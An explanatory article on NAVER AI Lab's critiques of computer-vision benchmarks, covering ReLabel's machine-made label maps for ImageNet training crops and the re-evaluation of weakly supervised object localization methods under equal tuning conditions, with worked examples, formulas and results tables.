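# NAVER AI Lab's critiques of dataset labels and evaluation practice: ReLabel, the localization re-evaluation and ECCV Caption

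## The lab, the benchmarks and the concepts needed

NAVER AI Lab is a research group inside NAVER, the South Korean internet company. Between 2020 and 2022 its researchers, some working with academic partners, published three studies of faults in the benchmarks used in computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. They usually treat a higher score as progress. In all three studies, the NAVER researchers and their partners asked whether the scores measured what people assumed they did.

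In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) replaced the training labels of ImageNet, the standard dataset for image classification. They named the result ReLabel. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) examined how researchers choose between versions of a model in weakly supervised object localization (WSOL), the task of finding where an object is after training only on labels identifying which object the image contains. They suspected that the reported gains came from unequal conditions, so they ran the methods again under equal ones. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) added correct answers that were missing from the answer key of a test in which models match images with captions.

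The localization study came first, when the lab was still called Clova AI Research and drew its staff from NAVER and its affiliate LINE Plus. The study's other co-authors worked at Yonsei University in Seoul and the University of Tübingen in Germany. Seong Joon Oh and Sanghyuk Chun co-wrote all three studies. Oh and Junsuk Choe led the localization study, and Sangdoo Yun led ReLabel, which Choe also worked on.

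Of these four, only Yun is still at the lab. Their home pages list Yun as a research director, Oh as an associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean technical university, and Choe as an assistant professor at Sogang University in Seoul. Chun has moved to Princeton University and still works on the problem behind the caption study. In *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning*, Chun and Russakovsky (2025) argue that an image will always fit many texts and a text will always fit many images. On a home page from the NAVER years, Chun wrote that existing evaluation protocols and metrics "often lack reliability" and listed this as a research interest.

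### ImageNet, MS-COCO Caption and the three kinds of data

The version of ImageNet relevant here has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, spread over 1,000 classes. Each image has a single label because of how the dataset was built. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) explains that the dataset's makers searched the internet for pictures of a given class and then asked human annotators whether that class was present. An annotator who confirmed "monitor" was not asked whether the picture also showed a desk and a mouse. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class is the recorded label.

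Machine learning researchers divide data into training, validation and test sets. Training adjusts a model's internal weights until its outputs fit the labels in the training data. Researchers then use the validation data to compare versions of the model and to set its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. They should use the test data only at the end, for the final score. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the localization study, points out that ImageNet's test set is not available. Many researchers therefore report their final results on the validation images, which they may also have used for tuning.

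The effect of a fault in a dataset depends on whether it is in the training, validation or test data. A wrong training label trains the model towards a wrong answer. If the validation data contain more information than the task allows, the model's developers get help that the evaluation doesn't account for. If the test data omit a valid answer, a correct response is scored as an error.

MS-COCO Caption pairs photographs of everyday scenes with captions that human annotators wrote, five for each image. Its test portion has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions. Given an image, a model must rank the captions by how well they fit, and given a caption, it must rank the images. The dataset records each caption as a match only for the image it was written about. A caption about a man playing tennis may fit dozens of other photographs, but the scoring rule treats these unrecorded matches, called false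 negatives, as wrong.

### From regional scores to one prediction

ReLabel and the localization study both depend on how common image classifiers compute class scores. The classifier divides the image into a grid of regions and computes a set of features for each region. Each feature is a number measuring how strongly some visual pattern appears there. The classifier averages each feature over the grid, then computes a score for each class by multiplying the averages by learned weights and adding the results.

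Both the averaging and the weighted sum are linear operations, so their order makes no difference. Write $g_d(r)$ for feature $d$ in region $r$, $w_{cd}$ for the weight that connects feature $d$ to class $c$, and $N$ for the number of regions. The score for class $c$ is then

$$h_c = \sum_d w_{cd}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_r g_d(r)\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r\left(\sum_d w_{cd}\,g_d(r)\right).$$

The bracket on the right is a class score for a single region. Class activation mapping (CAM), a 2016 method, takes these regional scores before averaging and arranges them on the grid to form a score map for the class.

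In an invented example, a photograph divided into a grid of four regions shows a dog across the top and a ball at the bottom right. The classifier has two features, "fur" and "roundness". The dog score is twice the fur value and the ball score is twice the roundness value.

| Region | Fur | Roundness | Dog score | Ball score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
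| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Averaging the features first gives 1.5 for fur, and so a dog score of 3. Averaging the four regional dog scores also gives 3. The ball score is 2 either way. The softmax, the standard conversion of scores into probabilities, turns 3 and 2 into about 73% for the dog and 27% for the ball, so the classifier answers "dog". This answer omits the ball and its position at the bottom right, which are both still in the table.

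Localization requires a box, which researchers usually get by dividing the map by its highest value, keeping the regions above a threshold, and drawing the tightest box around them. After the division, the dog map becomes 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. With a threshold of 0.2 the box covers the whole top row, and with a threshold of 0.6 it covers only the top left. Researchers grade a box by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is the top row, the larger prediction has an IoU of 1. The smaller one covers one of the row's two regions, so its IoU is 0.5, which just meets the common cut-off. The same map can therefore score 1 or 0.5 depending on the threshold.

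Yun and colleagues used the map for another purpose, to label crops. Standard training gives the model a random crop, which is a randomly chosen part of the image resized to full size, with the label of the whole image. A crop of the bottom right corner would show a ball but have the label "dog". Averaging the map over that corner alone gives 8 for the ball and 0 for the dog, which describes the crop much better. ReLabel stores such maps, called label maps, and takes the training target for each crop from them.

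Real grids are finer than the toy example's, with 14 by 14 or 28 by 28 regions in the localization study and 15 by 15 in ReLabel. More seriously, real regional scores may not be sensible, because training compares only their average with the label. A map can therefore score individual regions wrongly and still produce the right class.

### Earlier doubts about benchmark scores

By 2020 other groups had already begun to check how reliable the standard scores were. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new ImageNet validation set of 10,000 images. They collected photographs from Flickr, the image-hosting site used for the original set, and gave crowd workers the original instructions. Every model scored lower on the new set, generally by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original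 score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance could not explain a drop of this size, since the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point either way. The results also didn't fit overfitting to the old validation images, which researchers had been using to tune models for years. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the order of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Beyer and colleagues credit a later analysis with a different explanation, that the replication had accidentally introduced a statistical bias.

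The labels fared worse in these checks. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, in *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), had people record every valid class in an image instead of only one. Yun and colleagues report that this took five experts more than three months for 2,000 images, and that models that had seemed to surpass human accuracy again fell short of it under this kind of multi-label scoring.

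Beyer and colleagues covered the whole validation set and found three faults in its single labels. Many images contain several equally prominent objects. Annotators who saw one proposed class at a time accepted labels that look poor beside the alternatives, such as "passenger car" for a school bus. Some classes are effectively duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beyer and colleagues used six trained models as machine annotators, meaning models that produce labels or propose candidates for people to check. Five human raters then judged each candidate. For about half of the 50,000 images, all the models agreed with the original label and nobody checked it again, so any error the models had learned along with the label would have remained. The result, known as ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no label left.

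Recent progress looked smaller on the new labels. Each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. This was because some of the top models had learned which of several correct answers the ImageNet procedure tended to record. Pictures of desktop computers, for example, nearly always show a monitor and a keyboard too, and both are ImageNet classes. A model that picked at random among the correct answers would match the original label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, but two of the top models matched it 71.1% of the time.

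This result and the stable ranking that Recht and colleagues found could both be right, though they seem to clash. Recht and colleagues copied the old labelling procedure, so a model that had learned the biases of that procedure would probably have kept its advantage on their new images.

 The two findings are compatible: a ranking can be stable and still rest partly on the quirks of the labels.

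In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the ImageNet validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images contain more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% contain none. Most researchers still report accuracy on the 2012 labels.

A parallel criticism came from metric learning, where researchers train models to place similar items close together to allow search by similarity. Kevin Musgrave and colleagues, in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), compared methods under equal conditions and found that several years of reported gains had been marginal at best. They also objected to Recall@1, the share of queries whose first retrieved item is a recorded match. Chun and colleagues take up this point in the caption study, where they note that two models can both score near 100% on Recall@1 and still arrange the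 items quite differently.

The lab also had its own precedent in *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?* (2019), by Jeonghun Baek and colleagues, including Oh and Yun. The paper examined models that read words in photographs. Developers had trained and tested these models on different datasets, so the published scores did not show which model was better.

### The researchers' own methods

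The localization study tests two methods that the NAVER researchers had helped develop. Choe and Hyunjung Shim, his doctoral supervisor at Yonsei, had designed ADL (attention-based dropout layer), which hides the highest-scoring regions during part of training so that the model has to use the rest of the object. Yun had led the work on CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the labels to match. Both methods scored below plain CAM on average, ADL by 1.8 points and CutMix by 0.5 in the journal version, so there is little reason to suspect the researchers of tilting the comparison in their own favor.

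The caption study's results warrant more caution. Chun and colleagues tested PCME, an earlier model of Chun's, and ViLT, which co-author Wonjae Kim had developed. Both models were also among the five machine annotators that proposed candidate matches for people to check. A model that helped choose the candidates may have an advantage in a test built from them. Chun and colleagues acknowledge this risk and used five different models partly to reduce it.

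## Correcting ImageNet's training labels

ReaL and the other corrections described above applied only to the images used to test models, so the 1.28 million training images kept their single labels. Yun and colleagues argued that single labels do at least as much harm in training, because each label describes the whole image but a random crop may cover as little as 8% of it.

ReLabel measured how often random crops fail to match their image's label by comparing 100 crops from each of the 50,000 validation images with the boxes around the labelled objects. About 8% of the crops missed the object entirely, and only 23.5% had an IoU above 50% with the object's box. If the training images are similar, roughly 100,000 crops in every pass through the training data don't contain the labelled object.

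A large crop with a small dog in the middle has a low IoU but a correct label, so the 23.5% figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the labels are wrong. The 8% figure leaves out crops that clip a corner of the box and show mostly something else. The share of misleading labels is therefore probably above 8%, but these measurements don't show by how much.

### How ReLabel makes and uses its labels

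Relabeling the training set at the pace of Shankar and colleagues' experts would take people about 160 years. Yun and colleagues instead used a machine annotator, EfficientNet-L2, a large classifier trained on ImageNet and on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset. They resized each training image to 475 by 475 pixels without cropping it and ran it through the classifier once. They left out the averaging step, as CAM does, and so obtained a label map with scores for 1,000 classes in each cell of a 15 by 15 grid.

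Complete label maps for the whole training set would take up about 1 TB. Nearly all the scores are negligible, so ReLabel stores only the top five classes, which cuts the storage to about 10 GB. Making the maps took about 10 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 328 for training ResNet-50, the 50-layer classifier used in most of the tests.

A procedure they named LabelPooling then produces a target for each crop during training. RoIAlign, a technique from object detection, averages the map's scores inside the crop and interpolates where the crop's edge cuts through a region. Softmax turns the averages into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, then measures how far the model's probabilities $p_k$ are from the targets $t_k$:

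$$-\sum_k t_k \log p_k.$$

All this adds about 0.5% to the training time.

Suppose a photograph labeled "ox" in ImageNet shows an ox in the left half and a barn in the right. The map has two regions and there are only two classes, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Crop | Ox score | Barn score | ReLabel's target | Original target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 4 | 0 | ox 98%, barn 2% | ox 100% |
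| Right half | 1 | 3 | ox 12%, barn 88% | ox 100% |
| Whole image | 2.5 | 1.5 | ox 73%, barn 27% | ox 100% |

Suppose the model is given the right half of the image and assigns 80% to the barn and 20% to the ox, which is a good answer. Training pushes each class score in proportion to the target minus the model's probability. With the original label, the push is +0.8 for the ox and −0.8 for the barn, strongly towards the wrong answer. With ReLabel's target, it is about −0.08 for the ox and +0.08 for the barn, so the model hardly changes.

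It may seem odd that EfficientNet-L2 can recognize both objects, since its ImageNet training also used one label per image. Yun and colleagues explain this with the loss itself. Suppose the training set has many similar scenes with an ox and a barn, and half of them have the label "ox" and half "barn". The average loss is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{ox}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{barn}},$$

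which is lowest when both probabilities are ½. In general, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of the labels. A model that has to fit conflicting labels therefore learns to divide its answer between them.

This works only if the labels conflict. If nearly all such scenes had the label "ox", the model would learn to answer "ox" alone, and its maps might well leave out the other objects too. The risk is real. "Are we done with ImageNet?", which introduced the ReaL labels, found that strong models had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tended to record.

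### Results

Yun and colleagues compared ReLabel with the original labels and with two simpler remedies. Label smoothing takes a tenth of the weight from the recorded class and spreads it evenly over the others. Label cleaning, which the ReaL team proposed, removes training images whose label a strong classifier disputes. The table gives ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy in percent. The second column, taken from the appendix to the ReLabel paper, gives accuracy on the 10,000 new images that Recht and colleagues collected.

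| Training labels | ImageNet | New images | ReaL | Shankar and colleagues' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5 | 65.2 | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| Label smoothing | 78.0 | 66.0 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Label cleaning | 78.1 | 64.9 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| ReLabel | 78.9 | 67.3 | 85.0 | 86.1 |

The ReaL column is the most useful. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on both the original labels and ReaL, whereas it should have risen less on ReaL if ReLabel had mainly taught the model ImageNet's labeling habits. The 0.8-point gain on Shankar and colleagues' labels is weaker evidence because that set has few images.

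The other classifiers gained between 0.5 and 2.6 points, and ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, gained the most. Adding CutMix to ReLabel raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 80.2%. Yun and colleagues give no result for CutMix without ReLabel, so this figure doesn't show how much each method contributed.

Transfer to other tasks was uneven. After further training on five specialized datasets, the ReLabel model gained 3.8 points in accuracy on aircraft types but less than 0.4 on each of the other four datasets. Object detection on COCO improved by 0.5 points. In robustness tests, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 34.6% on images with deliberately misleading backgrounds, but only from 27.9% to 28.1% on images with blur, noise and similar damage. The large gain on backgrounds fits the idea behind ReLabel, because a model that is no longer trained to label a patch of grass "ox" should rely less on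 grass to recognize oxen.

### Truer labels or a copied model?

EfficientNet-L2 is about ten points more accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50. ReLabel's gains might therefore come from copying a stronger model, whether or not the labels are more accurate. Researchers do this deliberately in knowledge distillation, where they train a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Those probabilities show which classes look alike as well as which objects are present. For example, a teacher might assign a 20% probability of "wolf" to a picture of a husky. Yun and colleagues accept in a footnote that ReLabel is a kind of distillation in this broad sense.

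The ReLabel paper tried to separate the effects of using multiple labels and crop-specific labels by removing each in turn. For single labels, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring class. For whole-image labels, they averaged the entire label map instead of the part inside the crop.

| Labels for ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ReLabel (multi-label, for each crop) | 78.9 |
| Machine-made single label for each crop | 78.4 |
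| Machine-made multi-label for the whole image | 78.5 |
| Machine-made single label for the whole image | 77.5 |
| Original single label | 77.5 |

Replacing each ImageNet label with the teacher model's top prediction for the whole image didn't improve accuracy, so ReLabel doesn't work by correcting mistaken whole-image labels. Whole-image multi-labels raised accuracy by one point. They may help because they include the barn, or because they carry information from the teacher about which classes look alike, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The single labels for each crop are better evidence that more accurate labels help. They discard the teacher's finer probabilities and still raise accuracy by 0.9 points, apparently because each label now matches what its crop shows.

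An experiment on COCO, whose images already have several labels each, gives stronger evidence on this question. Yun and colleagues built label maps from object masks drawn by people, without using a teacher model. ResNet-50's mean average precision, which is averaged over all classes, rose from 69.0 with ordinary whole-image labels to 73.2 with the human maps and 72.7 with machine-made maps. For ResNet-101, the three scores were 76.6, 80.9 and 79.0. Matching labels to crops therefore helps by itself, and in this test human maps helped more than a model's. The gain from matching alone may be smaller on ImageNet, because COCO scenes are more crowded than most ImageNet photographs and their crops probably miss labelled objects more often.

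The remaining experiments fit either explanation. With the much weaker EfficientNet-B1 as annotator, accuracy fell to 76.1%, below the result for the original labels. A weaker model makes less accurate maps, but it is also a worse teacher. Giving ReLabel's target and the original label equal weight lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 78.3%. This drop would be expected if the original labels are often wrong for the crop, but distillation researchers also commonly leave out the original labels when the teacher is good.

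Yun and colleagues also ran ordinary distillation, in which the teacher processes every crop again during training. With EfficientNet-B7 as the teacher, ResNet-50 reached 79.0% after 78 GPU-days, while ReLabel came within 0.2 points of that in 13.6 GPU-days. This is good evidence that ReLabel takes less compute, but weaker evidence of how the two methods compare, because ReLabel had a stronger teacher, EfficientNet-L2. Ordinary distillation from that teacher would have taken 160 GPU-days, which was more compute than they had available.

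### Labels that nobody checked

People did not verify ReLabel's labels. Yun and colleagues published selected examples and otherwise relied on the accuracy of the models they trained as evidence of label quality. They did show that the labels become less certain, as they should, for crops that miss the object's box. The highest probability in the target averages below 0.6 for these crops, although the most probable class can still be wrong.

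Later measurements suggest that the annotator, EfficientNet-L2, is least reliable on the images whose labels most need correcting. Volkov and colleagues tested it against their corrected validation labels. It gave a correct answer about 95% of the time where the original label was right, but only 32% to 36% of the time where the original label was wrong. The mislabeled images are hard, and no model in the test reached 50% on them. Still, models that had depended less on ImageNet's labels did better. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, scored 40% to 46%. EfficientNet-L2 may do even worse on mislabeled training images, since it learned from their labels directly.

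Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) give an example of this in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*. In a photograph labelled "Chesapeake Bay retriever", they marked four regions, which their own method identified as the dog, a duck, a minivan and a garden cart. ReLabel's top class was the retriever in all four, although its probability was only 2% to 23% in the last three. They picked this single example to make their point, but it fits a known weakness of such maps. Each regional score draws on a wide area of the image, so the main object can affect the scores of the regions around it.

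### What other researchers made of it

Within months, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2021) published ReLabel's most direct successor, *All Tokens Matter*. It adapts label maps to vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process each patch as a "token". ReLabel reduces the map to one target per crop, while their method, token labeling, gives every patch its own target from the map. Token labeling then adds the average loss over the patches, at half weight, to the ordinary loss for the whole image. One of their models reached 82.5% accuracy with the original labels, 83.0% with ReLabel and 83.3% with token labeling.

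Their choice of annotators also bears on the question of copying. They mainly used a classifier trained on ImageNet alone, so private data isn't essential. They also report that an annotator with only 81.6% accuracy improved a model that reached 82.5% on its own, so that gain can't come from copying a more accurate model. The result seems to conflict with the harm that EfficientNet-B1 did in the NAVER experiments, but token labeling keeps a separate loss for the whole image, which may limit the damage from poor maps. In *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling* (2024), a later extension, a vision transformer makes the patch labels too.

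Researchers who regarded ReLabel as distillation were more critical. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, argued that the teacher and the student must receive exactly the same crop, and that training must last much longer than usual. When they computed the teacher's prediction once per image and reused it, the student began to overfit on ImageNet after about 600 passes through the data, whereas with identical crops it kept improving. Their ResNet-50 reached 80.3% accuracy after 300 passes and 82.8% in their best and longest run. But they did not test ReLabel, which falls between their two cases because its map is fixed while the target changes with the crop.

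Shen and Xing (2021) applied the same objection to ReLabel in *A Fast Knowledge Distillation Framework for Visual Recognition*. A label map comes from one pass over the whole image, so pooling part of it only approximates the teacher's prediction for the crop alone. They found that ReLabel's targets were overconfident for many crops and almost uniform across classes for a few others.

ReLabel's method of saving storage may explain the uniform targets. As Chen and colleagues describe the implementation, every class outside the stored five gets a score of zero, and softmax still gives each of those classes some probability. With 1,000 classes, a class that scores 10 while all the others score zero gets about 96% of the probability, but one that scores 5 gets only 13%. A crop with weak evidence for every class would therefore get a nearly uniform target.

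Shen and Xing's solution was to run the teacher on many random crops in advance, store its predictions with the crop coordinates, and reuse those crops in training. With EfficientNet-L2 as the teacher, ResNet-50 reached 79.8%, against 78.9% for ReLabel. They present this as a gain of about one point, but their training setup was also better. Without a teacher, their ResNet-50 scored 78.1%, against 77.5% in the NAVER experiments. Over these baselines, their method gained 1.7 points and ReLabel gained 1.4. For ResNet-101, ReLabel gained more, 2.6 points against 2.0. The objection is sound in principle, but these results don't show that the approximation loses much accuracy.

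### Where ImageNet's labels stand now

Chen and colleagues have since made a new set of labels for all the training images, partly using ReLabel. An algorithm that needs no labels first finds regions likely to contain an object. The researchers then use ReLabel's maps to select the regions that match the image's original label, and train a small classifier on those regions alone. This classifier then labels every region, including those that weren't selected. The result is an explicit list of the objects in each image, which ReLabel doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues count at least two labels in 20.5% of the training images.

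ResNet-50 does slightly worse with the newer labels than with ReLabel on the original validation labels (78.7% against 78.9%) but better on ReaL (85.6% against 85.0%). The improvement is larger on a multi-label version of Recht and colleagues' new images (81.0% against 79.4%). Unlike in the NAVER experiments, adding the original label helped, probably because the newer labels describe the whole image, for which the original label is usually correct, rather than a crop that may have missed the object. Human checking was again limited. One doctoral student reviewed 250 validation images, and nobody systematically checked the training labels.

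People have examined the validation set far more than the training set, but their corrections differ. About 15% of the images have more than one label in ReaL, compared with 33% in the version by Volkov and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the labeling rules. Volkov and colleagues first asked their seven trained annotators to label every visible object, then limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because the labels depended on how hard each person looked.

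Language models now help with this work. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, showed annotators images whose labels differed from the answers given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. They did neither in the other half, which is why the group still wants people to make the final decision.

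Volkov and colleagues are now using such suggestions in a second round of checks on the validation set. They make no claims about the training set and warn that their revised class definitions may not fit it, because the images in some classes show different things in the two sets.

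## Testing whether object localization had improved

ReLabel used score maps to label training crops. WSOL uses the same kind of map to locate objects. CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head. Later methods tried to spread the map over the whole object, mostly by hiding parts of the image or its features during training.

Most papers reported top-1 localization, the share of images for which the model gets both the class and the box right. By 2019 the best published score had risen from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues called these gains "illusory" in the conference version of their study, but wrote more cautiously in the journal version that the scores may overestimate the progress.

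### Location labels used for tuning

WSOL methods are supposed to learn without location labels, the boxes or pixel masks that mark where an object is. But researchers have to choose the threshold that turns a map into a box, and CAM's successors added further settings, such as how much of the image to hide. Choe and colleagues checked how earlier papers had made these choices. Hide-and-Seek, which hides random squares of each training image, chose a threshold by "observing a few qualitative results". Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL (Choe's own method) also compared settings by their scores on the test images. SPG ran a grid search over possible thresholds.

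Tuning a method with location labels gives it information it is meant to work without, and tuning on the test images also inflates the final score.

### Why class labels are not enough

Choe and colleagues argued that better discipline wouldn't solve the problem, because WSOL is ill-posed: class labels don't contain enough information to determine where the object is. Their argument treats an image as a collection of patches, each showing one "cue", such as a duck's head, a duck's foot or water. The model scores a patch by the probability that the image belongs to the class, given that cue. Suppose it knows all these probabilities exactly. A threshold can then separate the object from the background without error only if

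$$p(\text{duck}\mid\text{object cue}) \;\ge\; p(\text{duck}\mid\text{background cue})$$

for every object cue and every background cue. If the condition holds, the threshold can go between the two groups. If it fails for some pair, any threshold low enough to keep the object cue also lets in the background cue.

The duck example comes from the study, but the numbers below are invented. Half of the training images show ducks.

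| Patch | Share of duck images | Share of other images | Probability of "duck" given the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-like | 2% | 1% | 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 |
| Water | 40% | 5% | 40 / (40 + 5) = 0.89 |
| Water, with more lakes among the other images | 40% | 25% | 40 / (40 + 25) = 0.62 |

With only the first two rows, a threshold that includes the feet also includes the lake. The third row fixes this by making water without ducks common enough that water is weaker evidence of a duck than feet are. Choe and colleagues recommend this fix, along with collecting more duck pictures that show the feet.

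The localization re-evaluation illustrates the problem with photographs that show far more lake than feet, but abundant water alone doesn't cause it. In the repaired example, water still covers 20 times as much of the duck images as feet do. The problem depends on how much more common each cue is in duck images than in other images. The repair lowers that ratio from 8 to 1.6 for water, below the ratio of 2 for feet.

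The result concerns only perfect separation, and a box that misses only a duck's feet may still be good enough. It also covers only methods that score each patch by how well it predicts the class, so it may not apply to a model that has learned from some other source that feet and body belong together. But CAM and its early successors do score patches this way, and their best compromise between losing feet and including water depends on where ducks appear in the images.

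The tuning mattered a lot on CUB. When Choe and colleagues picked settings at random, 66% of the resulting models did worse than a blob placed at the center of every image. They suspect CUB is especially hard for WSOL because every image contains a bird, so the classifier never has to learn what distinguishes birds from their surroundings.

### Equal conditions for every method

Since some location labels seemed unavoidable, Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of them. They divided each dataset into three sets that shared no images.

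| Number of images | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with class labels only | about 1.2 million | 5,994 | 29,819 |
| Tuning, with location labels | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Testing, with location labels | 10,000 | 5,794 | 5,000 |

For ImageNet's tuning set, they drew 18,532 boxes on new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. For CUB's tuning set, they found new bird photographs on Flickr and kept only those that three people accepted. They also built a third dataset, a WSOL benchmark of 100 classes, from Google's OpenImages collection, which has pixel masks. Nobody had yet tuned a method for the new benchmark.

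For each combination of method, dataset and network, they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that localized best on the tuning images. They used three networks (VGG, Inception and ResNet-50) and the same batch size and number of training passes for all methods. The search took about 9,000 GPU-hours. To save time on ImageNet, they searched with a tenth of the training images. They checked this shortcut by comparing the rankings of settings from the small and full training sets. The rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.743, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

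They also replaced top-1 localization, because a better classifier can raise it without any improvement in the boxes. Their measures use the map for the correct class, whether or not the model would have predicted that class. MaxBoxAcc is the share of images whose predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, at the threshold $\tau$ that gives the highest share over the whole dataset:

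$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}=\max_{\tau}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{IoU}\big(\text{box}_n(\tau),B_n\big)\ge 0.5\right].$$

Here $B_n$ is the true box for image $n$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. MaxBoxAccV2, the successor to MaxBoxAcc, averages the results for IoU cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also considers every connected area above the threshold and uses the box that fits best, whereas MaxBoxAcc draws a box only around the largest area.

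Where masks are available, PxAP (pixel average precision) avoids choosing a threshold at all. At each threshold, precision $P$ is the share of selected pixels that belong to the object, and recall $R$ is the share of the object's pixels that the map selects. PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$\text{PxAP}=\sum_l P(\tau_l)\,\big[R(\tau_l)-R(\tau_{l-1})\big].$$

The journal version computes this for each class and averages the results, which gives mPxAP.

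### The results

The table shows the journal version's results, averaged over the three networks. ImageNet scores are MaxBoxAccV2 and the others are mPxAP. The rows for CAM's successors give the difference in points from CAM.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
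| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Model trained on the tuning labels | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Centered blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

None of the five successors beats CAM on average. A sixth, GC-Net, has results in this comparison only for ImageNet, where it scored 9.9 points below CAM.

CAM's lead over the closest methods is too small to mean much. In the conference version, which used MaxBoxAcc and PxAP, Hide-and-Seek was 0.2 points ahead of CAM when each model was taken at its best point during training. The researchers later rejected this way of choosing models because localization scores fluctuate early in training and the peak is mostly noise. Scaling the maps differently also put CutMix 0.2 points ahead. Which method ranks first therefore depends on details of the evaluation, but no successor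 improved much on CAM in any of these versions.

The comparison with the few-label baseline is more damaging to WSOL. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network directly on the images that the other methods had used only for tuning: 10 per class for ImageNet, 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. This baseline beat CAM by 7.8 points on average, without using the much larger training sets. One labeled image per class was enough to pass CAM on CUB and OpenImages, and three were enough on ImageNet. This is easier on CUB than it sounds, since one image per species still provides 200 pictures of birds. Even so, a developer with these labels would usually do better to train on them than to tune a WSOL method with them. Choe and colleagues proposed that the field study methods that learn from both class labels and location labels.

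### Where the earlier gains came from

Earlier papers often tested on different networks and datasets, so their results were hard to compare. Top-1 localization also made comparison harder because it depends on classification accuracy as well as box quality. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL classified images 2.8 and 2.3 points more accurately than CAM on average, which would raise their scores even if their boxes were no better.

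Fixed thresholds could also make a method look better than it was. The CAM paper used a threshold of 0.2 and the CutMix paper 0.15, and papers differed in how they scaled the maps beforehand. In the earlier toy example, a threshold of 0.6 cut off the half of the dog that scored 0.5. A method that raised the 0.5 to 0.7 would capture the whole dog at that threshold and look much better, but a threshold of 0.2 gives both maps a perfect box. Choe and colleagues saw the same effect in real maps. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the scores over more of the object, but the best box from each map was hardly better than CAM's.

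ADL and Hide-and-Seek did better when they hid regions less often, and ACoL did better when it erased less. All three methods improved as they became more like plain CAM.

### Was the comparison fair?

ADL's developers have the strongest grounds for complaint about the re-evaluation. They had reported 52.4% top-1 localization on CUB with the VGG network, but ADL reached only 39.2% when retested. Choe and colleagues attribute the drop to the shorter training they used for all methods, which left ADL a weaker classifier. Its score for localization alone barely changed, at 75.6% compared with the 75.4% originally reported. The shared limit on training could still have affected other results, since the researchers found that training length and batch size can change MaxBoxAcc by about 10 points.

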